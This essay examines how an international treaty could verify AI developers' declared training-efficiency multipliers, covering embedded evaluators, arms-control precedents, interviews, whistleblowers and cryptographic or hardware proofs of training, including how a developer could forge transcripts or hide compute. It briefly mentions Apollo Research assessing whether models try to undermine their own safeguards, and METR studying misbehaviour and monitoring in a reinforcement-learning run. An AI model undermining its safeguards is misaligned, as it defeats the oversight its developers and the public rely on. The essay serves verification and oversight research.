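Outside review at Anthropic began on a smaller scale. For a pilot review in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages the company removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

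Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to arrange an external review when a risk report covers models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer receives a nearly complete report and comments publicly on the reasoning and the redactions, but may not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. These rules would allow a reviewer to say that a declared multiplier was wrong, but not to explain why, and the policy does not require reviewers to check multipliers.

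On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in each company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Some information, such as compute and training details, was too commercially sensitive to publish, it said, so outsiders would examine it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

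They are not allowed to see the model architecture. This may matter little for a study of safety practices, but the architecture is part of the training recipe, so an inspector who could not see it could not confirm which recipe the company had used.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements describe narrower projects:

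| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a second study of monitoring planned | Limited to that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

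Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that assessors at OpenAI can see source code, training data and intermediate copies of models, depending on the project. An efficiency inspector would need much the same access. But OpenAI decides what each assessor can see and may withhold information to protect its intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

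OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it committed to independent assessment of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, while Illinois has an audit law that companies can't opt out of. However, no American state can give a rival country's inspectors a right of entry.

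*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and its partners, is the most complete plan for such audits. It defines four assurance levels. The first is the best current practice. The second, which Brundage and colleagues set as a near-term goal for leading developers, gives auditors more internal information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the fourth level, because the developer has a strong reason to lie about its multiplier. But Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

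Their auditors would see training processes and compute allocation, so they could collect most of the information needed to verify a multiplier. But the audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. As of December 2026, no existing or proposed arrangement required auditors to check training efficiency. METR's one-off, eleven-week study came closest.

### How earlier treaties protected secrets

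The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the most intrusive access of the three precedents most often relevant here. But its rules on managed access let a state facing a short-notice inspection cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. The state can limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases admit only certain inspectors to part of a site. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

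A confidentiality annex protects what the inspectors learn. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and each facility's agreement sets rules for storing confidential information on site. A commission settles disputes over breaches.

These methods work because a chemical inspector knows what to look for, so an instrument can search for a nerve agent or its breakdown products and ignore the company's legal products. But there is no list of forbidden efficiency gains. An unexpected multiplier might come from the optimiser, the data or a small change in how the network passes information between its layers, so the cause could be anything the developer covered up. States also requested no challenge inspections in the Convention's first 25 years, although these are among its strongest powers and managed access was designed for them.

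Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors saw far less. The treaty banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 went on building the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. Without having to enter the production halls, they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed part of the contents of missile canisters, and could have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in a similar way.

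Checking what passes through a portal works when a violation involves a physical object that inspectors can recognise by its size and shape. Two finished models can look identical from outside, as files of numbers, even if one took 20 times as much compute to train as the other. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could count the chips going in, which helps to verify physical compute, but they would learn nothing about the training method.

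The Montreal Protocol protects confidential data by combining figures. Each country reports its production, imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances to a secretariat. A detailed figure could reveal one company's output, so when a country marks its data as confidential, the secretariat can publish weighted totals for groups of substances. An AI treaty could similarly make a country's total effective compute public while keeping each company's physical compute and multiplier private. But if the country had only one large developer, the total would be that developer's effective compute. A rival that could estimate the developer's physical compute from satellite images or electricity records could then divide the total by that estimate to get the multiplier.

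The Protocol can also rely on countries' own reports because atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although countries had reported almost no production, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. No comparable measurement would reveal an understated multiplier. Tests of the finished model come closest, but a developer can interfere with them.

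### What inspectors take home in their heads

Inspectors at Votkinsk could count missiles without learning how to build them. An efficiency inspector, however, has to understand a training method well enough to judge how much it improves efficiency, and that is enough to repeat it. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in one sentence, such as how to correct the balance between model size and training data.

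Taking away documents and phones protects code, data and exact settings, which are harder to memorise, but it does not solve this problem. OpenAI already has a secure on-site environment for its assessors, and a treaty could require that every note stay there. This would make inspections slower and less reliable. Inspectors could not take a puzzling result to an outside specialist, and a colleague who questioned the verdict a year later would have to go back to the site to see why they had reached it.

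The treaty could divide the work so that nobody sees the whole recipe, with one group studying the optimiser, another the data and a third the architecture. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But the parts of a recipe affect one another. If three groups each measured one component and a fourth multiplied their results, the verdict could be badly wrong, and nobody would see enough of the recipe to notice.

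Banning inspectors from working for AI developers afterwards would remove the simplest way for them to profit from what they learn. Efficiency secrets lose value quickly, so the ban need not last for decades. If a rival's own methods improve 3-fold a year, it makes up a 2.5-fold disadvantage in about ten months. A two-year ban would outlast much of that advantage, although a rival that combined the secret with its own progress could still gain. The ban would also leave fewer inspectors to choose from, because anyone able to judge a frontier training recipe could earn a great deal by working on one, and would have to give up the best-paid years of a career. Nor would it stop an inspector from telling someone else the secret.

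Hiring citizens of neutral countries would reduce the risk that an inspector feels loyal to a rival state. But many people with the necessary experience, including citizens of neutral countries, gained it at American or Chinese companies, and some neutral countries have their own AI industries. Inspections would also need a fairly large staff. If each one took six people, as METR's and Apollo's current projects do, a treaty that covered ten developers at the same time would need 60 inspectors.

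The inspectorate would know the methods of every leading developer, so it would become a target too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. An agency that held several states' training secrets would have to expect intelligence services to try to steal them.

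Software could do some of the inspectors' reading, as it might in a sealed facility. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share with a person. But both sides would have to trust the model to detect code that the developer had written to mislead it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can interview staff, who know what the company did even if its records are incomplete or false. An inspector could ask several engineers separately which optimiser the last large run used, which experiment persuaded the company to adopt it and who objected. People who had rehearsed a false story would find it hard to agree on such details. Baker and colleagues treat interviews as one of six layers of verification, and value them because they are simple, have precedents and need little new technology. Interviews are less reliable when the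 people involved in a violation lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

The inspector would have to choose whom to interview. At OpenAI, assessors may speak freely only with approved staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. Assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others. Mowshowitz quotes another rule, that Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo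 may report the refusal. These terms may suit a study that both sides want, but an employee who knew that the company had understated its multiplier would have to reveal it with the company's knowledge.

Choosing interviewees at random would help, but only with many interviews. Suppose 20 of a developer's 400 researchers know that the declaration is false, and each would admit it or reveal it by mistake in one interview out of five. The inspector would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding out with 15 interviews, roughly the number METR conducted at Anthropic, and about a 64 per cent chance with 100. Both figures would be much lower if the 20 were chosen for their loyalty or feared prison.

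A whistleblower programme does not depend on the inspector picking the right person. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public channels through which staff could report violations, and consider them nearly ready to use. It is unclear how well these channels would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are, and what happens to those who speak. An engineer at a private company might lose a job and very valuable shares, while one in a secret state laboratory could be charged with treason. A treaty could promise rewards and asylum, but the informant would still have to reach the inspectors, perhaps with family still at home.

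Potential informants also have to know that something is wrong. Hundreds of engineers may know a recipe's true efficiency, but very few would see the figure their government sends to an international body, so most would never learn that the two differ. Anthropic's policy is a partial model. The company shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, partly so they can raise concerns about what the public version leaves out, and it lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. A treaty could similarly require each developer to show its declared multiplier to everyone who works on training. People who could recognise a false figure would then see it, though more people could also leak the multiplier when it is accurate.

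## Cryptographic and hardware proof of how a model was trained

A developer can use cryptography, or chips that sign records of their own work, to prove that a stated computation produced a stated model. This evidence depends much less on an inspector's judgement or an engineer's honesty, and can be checked without showing the verifier the developer's code, data or finished weights (the values of the model's parameters).

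A proof of this kind does not establish a multiplier. Even if the developer in the running example proved beyond doubt that its code performed 10²⁶ operations on its data and produced its model, the verifier would not know whether the multiplier was 8 or 20. The multiplier compares the developer's recipe with the reference recipe, and the training run does not include that comparison. To prove a multiplier, the parties also have to prove the comparison, as an additional computation.

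Once the reference curve exists, the comparison takes very little computing relative to the training run. Proving that the model and recipe in the comparison are the ones the developer used is much harder. Neither tests of the finished model nor paired tests prove this, so cryptography and hardware could help most here.

### Commitments

A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's contents at a particular date without revealing them. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, and sends only the hash to the verifier. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

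In the running example, the developer would commit to its code, settings and training data at the start, and to the weights at regular intervals and at the end. It should mix a secret random number into each file before hashing, because a rival could otherwise hash public datasets and look for a match. For a large dataset, the developer can hash each piece separately and hash the list of hashes, so that it can later reveal one piece and show that it belonged to the original dataset.

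All this takes little computation. A training set of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each fills 60 terabytes, and a machine that hashes one gigabyte a second would finish it in about 17 hours. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working platform that trains a model from a customer's data and settings, then issues a signed record with hashes that outsiders can check. The platform handles only tables and images so far.

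A commitment does not prove that the developer trained with the committed recipe. It is also hard to commit to data that does not exist yet. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which the model may generate its own data during training. The developer would have to commit to each batch as it appeared.

### Re-running random parts of the training

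Shavit's proposal would show whether the developer used the files it committed to. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code, the settings, the data in order of use, and periodic copies of the weights, or checkpoints. Training is nearly deterministic, so the same code and data, starting from the same weights, lead to almost the same result. A verifier can therefore test a transcript by repeating short parts of it. Shavit's procedure keeps the contents confidential:

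1. During training, the developer saves the transcript and sends the verifier only hashes of its parts.
2. After receiving the hashes, the verifier picks segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. The developer brings the files for those segments to a trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training steps, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones.
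5. It reports a pass if every distance is within an agreed tolerance and a fail otherwise. A fail leads to an investigation.

Once a training transcript passes verification, the cluster can run other programs on it without revealing its contents. Shavit suggests using them to check the training data or benchmark scores, but a program could also calculate an efficiency multiplier.

The verifier does not need to repeat the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so

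chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 0.02 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The total number of segments makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than *k*.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
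| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If the developer in the running example trained with its new recipe and attached last year's code to the checkpoints, nearly every segment would be false and a handful of checks would expose it. A more careful developer would also train a second model with last year's recipe, record that training accurately, and use one false segment to jump from the second model's weights to those of the real one. In a transcript of 10,000 segments, 100 random checks would find the jump only 1 per cent of the time. The verifier could ask for the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which Shavit thinks developers may have to disclose anyway, and always check the segment with the largest. The developer might then spread the jump over many segments, but random checks would be more likely to find a false segment.

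Nobody has shown how to rule out such forgeries. The method builds on proof of learning, which was meant to settle who owns a model, and other researchers have published ways to fool that earlier method. Shavit's problem is harder because the forger has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. He suggests some partial defences, such as requiring every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed, so the developer could not pass off a partly trained model as a fresh start. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for undeclared nuclear activity.

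The cost depends on segment length. If the developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 segments, checking 100 of them takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 29 days and $1.4 million on a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips at the speed and price assumed earlier. With a million segments, 100 checks would take seven hours and cost $14,000, but the developer would have to store a hundred times as many checkpoints. At 10 terabytes per checkpoint, storage would rise from 100 petabytes to 10 exabytes. Shavit expects the costs of storage and checking to rise roughly in line with training compute, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent.

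### A block-by-block audit of fine-tuning

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and measured a related system, AFTUNE, in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. It serves a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model but is not allowed to see the weights. The customer supplies the data and settings and wants to know whether the company followed them.

AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model, which process data one after another, for a few training steps. During training, the company records each block's inputs and outputs, along with its weights before and after, and sends the customer hashes of these records. The customer later picks blocks to check. A secure enclave, a protected area inside an ordinary processor, repeats the calculations for each chosen block and compares the results with the record. Because one block's outputs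 are the next block's inputs, the separate checks together form a check of the whole run, and the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on open language models, with batches of 2,048 training examples:

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training time without AFTUNE | 63 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Extra training time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
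| Storage | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |

Larger blocks made the recording cheaper but took longer to check.

The chance of catching cheating depends on how many blocks it affects. For the smaller model, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 per cent of blocks would give an 87 per cent chance of detecting a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the company altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, the customer would have to check half of all blocks for an even chance of detecting it. A false multiplier is more like skipping steps, since a different optimiser or architecture would leave traces in almost every block.

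A treaty verifier would be in a weaker position than AFTUNE's customer because it would not know what the data and settings should be, and could only check that they matched the developer's commitments. Recording a billion training examples would also take about 87 petabytes of storage at the lowest rate measured for the 14-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model is much larger. Storing fewer checkpoints would reduce this, but the developer would then have to reproduce the missing ones exactly if the verifier asked for them.

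### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the trusted cluster. The developer translates the computation into a large system of equations and produces a short proof that it knows secret numbers satisfying them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing else about those numbers. In principle, a developer could prove that training with committed code and data for a given number of steps produced the committed weights. The verifier would not need to access or trust the chips.

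The largest network in a recent comparison of systems that prove actual training steps has only 10.1 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, the system used for that network, took nearly 15 minutes to prove one step, although checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. Each Kaizen proof also confirms the previous one, so the final proof stays small however long the training lasts, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). For a network of about the same size, *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update on a batch of 64 examples in under a second.

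Even at one second per update, proving a frontier training run is far from practical. zkDL's update takes about 4 × 10⁹ operations by the parameter-based formula, so proving a run of 10²⁶ operations at that rate would take one machine roughly 800 million years, or a million machines 800 years. Re-running the training takes far fewer resources. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) repeated a simple task from an earlier zero-knowledge study, which had needed 72 seconds and 350 megabytes for one pass of training. Training and auditing it by re-execution took 7 seconds and 106 kilobytes.

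*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-knowledge proofs to models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. The proofs could cover part of post-training, but they would not show how the developer trained the original model, which uses most of the compute.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving the result of training instead of the training itself. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on it. For a 512-token text, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 chip for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The auditor can check it in less than half a second. Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate benchmarks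 of the main operations, run on synthetic data, rather than by timing a complete proof.

A proof of loss would let the verifier estimate a multiplier without receiving the weights, but the proof would have to cover a lot of text. In an earlier example, a difference in total loss of about 0.009 separated a multiplier of 20 from one of 8. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2, an average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09, ten times that difference. A million tokens would cut the error to 0.002, and for a 13-billion-parameter model the proofs would take one chip three days. Comparing the model with reference models on the same text would reduce the number of tokens needed.

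The method would cause other problems in a treaty. The proof covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to an integer format, which may have a slightly different loss from the original. The auditor also has to know the architecture, which is part of what the developer wants to keep secret. Like any test of a finished model, the proof does not show that the developer committed to its best one.

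### Confidential computing inside the chip

A chip can also produce signed evidence of what it computed, called an attestation. With secure boot, the chip starts only software with an approved signature. Confidential computing then runs a program in an isolated part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program, its inputs and its outputs, and signs the hashes with a private key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier with the manufacturer's public key can confirm that a particular program turned one committed file into another. An attestation could cover the calculation of a multiplier as easily as a training step.

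Some versions of these features are already common in AI chips because customers want to protect their models and data. But running everything inside an enclave on an ordinary processor is far too slow. When Jin and colleagues tried it with a small image model, training took 211 seconds instead of 7. Large language models did not fit in the enclave's memory. AI chips with their own enclaves are starting to appear, but support varies by chip type.

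Baker and colleagues make on-chip security the first of their six layers of verification, and think it could eventually check a developer's claims with the smallest margin of error. They also consider its security problems severe. The verifier has to trust the chip's supplier, and may have to insist that the developer replace older, insecure chips.

Physical attacks have defeated commercial secure enclaves. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to its own chips could forge their signatures, so he would have inspectors examine a random sample of the chips for damage afterwards. In his design, each chip also pauses at random moments, hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory, and keeps the hash for the inspectors. The developer then has to produce a training transcript with weights that match those hashes. A forged transcript would have to match both the files the developer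 submitted and hashes taken at moments the developer could not predict.

### Devices outside the chip

Monitoring devices outside the chip could work with hardware that developers already own. Baker and colleagues describe two layers of such monitoring. In the first, network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and a trusted computer later checks whether the data fits the declared training run. In the second, sensors measure quantities such as electricity use, and the verifier checks whether the declared work accounts for the measured total.

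*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a tap on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device there hashes all the data going in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the developer a copy of what is sent, so the developer can check that it contains nothing but hashes. The developer stores the original data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the developer has to bring the matching data to a secure facility. In a treaty, the tap could show that the training data in a transcript entered the data centre on the date claimed.

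This design doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and think the design could work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. It still needs testing in hardware. A tap at the gateway can't show what happens inside the data centre, so a developer could run a secret computation there as long as it did not send the results out. Extra taps on the cables between chips could record some of the data used in training.

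A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would monitor chips more closely, using a separate security processor next to the AI chip to watch the data going in and out, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a processor could count operations without counting any twice, hash the training data and sign statements about the training techniques. It might also prove that the chip had not performed some forbidden operation, by accounting for all of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues write that the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chip, although simpler ones could be added to existing machines.

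### A full protocol for the running example

The developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and a true multiplier of 20, under a cap of 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Nobody has combined the methods above to check such a run, but the parties could do it as follows:

1. Before any training, the treaty fixes the reference recipe, the reference curve, the rules for choosing test text and the program that will calculate the result.
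2. The developer commits to its code, settings, random seed and training data.
3. During training, it commits to each checkpoint. Chips or network taps record hashes at moments the developer can't predict.
4. When training ends, the developer commits to the final weights. Only then does the verifier choose the segments to check and reveal the test text to the trusted cluster.
5. The cluster re-runs the chosen segments and counts the operations in the whole transcript, which gives the physical compute, 10²⁶.
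6. It measures the loss of the final model on the test text and finds the same loss on the reference curve, at 2 × 10²⁷ operations. This is the effective compute. If the treaty also counts post-training, the cluster uses test scores instead of loss.
7. It trains several small models with the committed recipe, as in a paired test, and checks that their projected multiplier is close to 20.
8. It signs a statement that the run was not within the cap. Nothing else leaves the building.

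The declared multiplier of 8 does not affect the verdict, so the developer gains nothing by understating it. The transcript also makes it much harder for the developer to submit a weaker recipe to the paired test, because the cluster has already checked that the committed recipe produced the real model. If the developer made its model worse at the very end of training to lower its effective compute, the cluster could also test earlier checkpoints and count the best one.

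A signature does not make the measurement more accurate. If the verifier's estimate of the reference curve's exponent were off by 10 per cent, as in an earlier example, a true multiplier of 12 could be measured as 8.8, and the cluster would sign a statement that an illegal run was legal.

The parts of this protocol are at very different stages:

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Hashing and signing files | In everyday use |
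| Saving code, data order and checkpoints | Possible now, but exact repetition at frontier scale is hard |
| Re-running sampled parts of a run | Prototype for fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters (AFTUNE) |
| Detecting forged transcripts | Unsolved research problem |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's loss | Prototype, with separate operations timed at sizes up to 13 billion parameters |
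| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Prototype for networks of about 10 million parameters |
| Confidential computing in chips | On sale, but not secure against a state that holds the chip |
| Network taps and FlexHEG processors | Designs that need building and testing |
| Trusted cluster | Unbuilt |
| Multiplier program and signed verdict | Unbuilt |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that developers will be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is substantial progress. However, they found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, and they recommend pilot programmes in which companies volunteer to be checked and other experts try to cheat the system.

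### Runs that do not repeat exactly

Even on the same kind of chip, two repetitions of a training run may not match exactly. When thousands of chips add numbers in a slightly different order, the rounding changes and the results gradually diverge. The verifier has to tolerate enough difference for honest developers to pass, but a wider tolerance makes cheating easier.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the rounding errors in fine-tuning were much smaller than the changes an attacker would need to make to the weights. Checking a finished model's answers was less reliable, because with the 16-bit numbers common in AI, an attacker could hide a harmful change within normal rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, there was a clear gap between the two. A developer that swapped one training recipe for another would probably change the weights far more than rounding does, at least over a short segment.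 Rounding errors grow with the length of the segment, which is another reason to store checkpoints often.

Developers could also remove the randomness. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software that makes the arithmetic in a large production model fully repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. This works best if the verifier has the same chips as the developer and knows exactly how the developer divided the work among them. A trusted cluster with different chips would need software that imitates the developer's hardware, and so far researchers have built such software for individual components of a chip.

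### Training that the developer never declares

Even a flawless proof about one training run provides no evidence about a second run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the verifier's task of confirming what the developer declares from its task of making sure that no large computation goes undeclared, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

With a multiplier of 20, the developer in the running example is allowed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It could declare a run of that size, pass every check, and then secretly continue training the same model with another 5 × 10²⁵. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so the secret training would be about 4 per cent of its yearly work. A verifier that relied on chip hours or electricity could easily miss that, since utilisation can vary from 20 to 60 per cent.

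Random inspections of chips would be more sensitive. Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year among 100,000 chips would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, if each chip saved a record of its weights about once every ten days. With 10 million chips, the same chance would require about 6,000 inspections a year. His guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a record from the first half of a run does not show that the developer exceeded the limit. The inspectors also need a complete list of the developer's chips. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all.

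There would be legitimate reasons to exempt some chips, since researchers use the same hardware for climate models and other scientific work. But Shavit knows of no simple way to tell such a program from AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. Inspectors would monitor chip use on site at all times, and if they could not rule out forbidden use, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The draft also suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would make large-scale training difficult while still letting the chips run finished models.

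Secret computing can also enter a declared run through its training data. A developer could train a large teacher model at a hidden site, have it write a trillion tokens of excellent text, and bring them to the declared data centre. The transcript would be accurate, and every segment would pass. The hash of the text shows when it existed, but not how much computing went into writing it. The cluster's measurement of the final model's loss would still capture the model's full effective compute, but the teacher's compute would be missed under a treaty that counted it separately.

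### Chips that the other side designed or holds

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. The verifier has to worry that a chip designed in the developer's country has a hidden way to switch off the logging, or that its manufacturer kept a copy of the private key, while the developer has to worry that a chip designed in the verifier's country will send the developer's secrets abroad. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check that a factory has not tampered with a chip, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. A software update can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is in use.

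Public designs would make such flaws easier to find. Google has produced an open design for the part of a chip that stores its keys and checks its software, and by 2023 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed to adopt a similar one, Caliptra. But a verifier still has to confirm that the actual chip matches the public design. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, along with tamper-proofing and a highly vetted open design for confidential computing.

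Each side could instead use its own equipment, as in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. This works for a tap because hashing is simple enough for both sides to repeat. Re-running a frontier model's training is a much larger task, and the developer would have to load its code and data onto the verifier's machines.

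## Why rival states may refuse to make efficiency auditable

Even if a verifier could check a multiplier without revealing the training method to the other side, a state might still refuse because the multiplier is itself worth hiding. Checking can accidentally leak the method through an inspector's memory, a compromised chip or a stray copy of the files, but it reveals the multiplier even when everything works, because reporting that number is the purpose of the check.

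### What rivals learn from the number

If a rival state whose best developer has a multiplier of 8 learns about the developer with a true multiplier of 20, it knows that a further 2.5-fold gain is possible, which helps it set its research budget. Researchers often drop a line of work because they can't tell whether it is hopeless or only unfinished, and knowing that someone else has succeeded is a good reason to continue.

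If the declared multiplier rose from 8 to 20 within a year, the rival can also look for what changed that year. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) warns that analysts could combine even a narrow compliance report with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications to work out a laboratory's development schedule.

Both sides also learn who is ahead and by how much. Heim and Koessler worried that this would intensify the race between companies, and it could do the same between states.

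Finally, anyone who knows the multiplier can calculate how much a known stock of chips can do. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation. That is 10²⁸ effective FLOP with a multiplier of 8, and 2.5 × 10²⁸ with a multiplier of 20. If a government restricting chip sales to a rival had assumed a multiplier of 8 and learned that the true figure was 20, it would know that it had to cut the rival's chip supply by a further 60 per cent to get the effect it had planned.

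A low multiplier can be just as sensitive. A state with a million chips and a multiplier of 3 looks stronger than it is if others know only its chip count, and declaring the multiplier would reveal this to its allies as well as its rivals.

### Reporting less

The parties could agree to report less than the full number. A report with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information on average, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice of four bands at most 2. The table shows what a rival would learn about a developer with a multiplier of 20 that ran 10²⁶ operations under a cap of 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

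| Report | Possible forms | Most it can carry | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the cap, yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | The run broke the cap |
| Below 3, 3 to 10, 10 to 30, or above 30 | 4 | 2 bits | The multiplier is between 10 and 30 |
| A number from 1 to 100, to two significant figures | 181 | 7.5 bits | The multiplier is 20 |
| The same for four sizes of training run | 181⁴ | 30 bits | The multiplier is 20, and how it grows with scale |

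The yes-or-no answer reveals much more to a rival that also knows the physical compute. A pass means that the multiplier is no higher than the cap divided by the number of physical operations. Under a cap of 10²⁷ effective operations, an honest developer with a multiplier of 20 that wanted the best legal model would run 5 × 10²⁵ physical operations. The rival could divide the cap by that number and get 20. If the developer had stayed 20 per cent below the cap to be safe, the same division would give 25, which is still close. A yes-or-no answer therefore protects the multiplier only if the physical compute is also secret or the developer trains well below its limit.

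A series of reports reveals more than any one of them. Suppose a developer reports its band every quarter and its multiplier grows 3-fold a year. In the quarter when it moves into the band from 10 to 30, a rival knows that the multiplier passed 10 within the last three months, so it can be no higher than about 13. The date of the next crossing gives the rate of growth. If the multiplier never falls, twenty quarterly reports can form 1,771 different sequences, so they carry at most about 11 bits. That is well below the 40 bits that twenty unrelated reports could carry, because most reports repeat the one before, but it is more than a single declaration to two significant figures carries.

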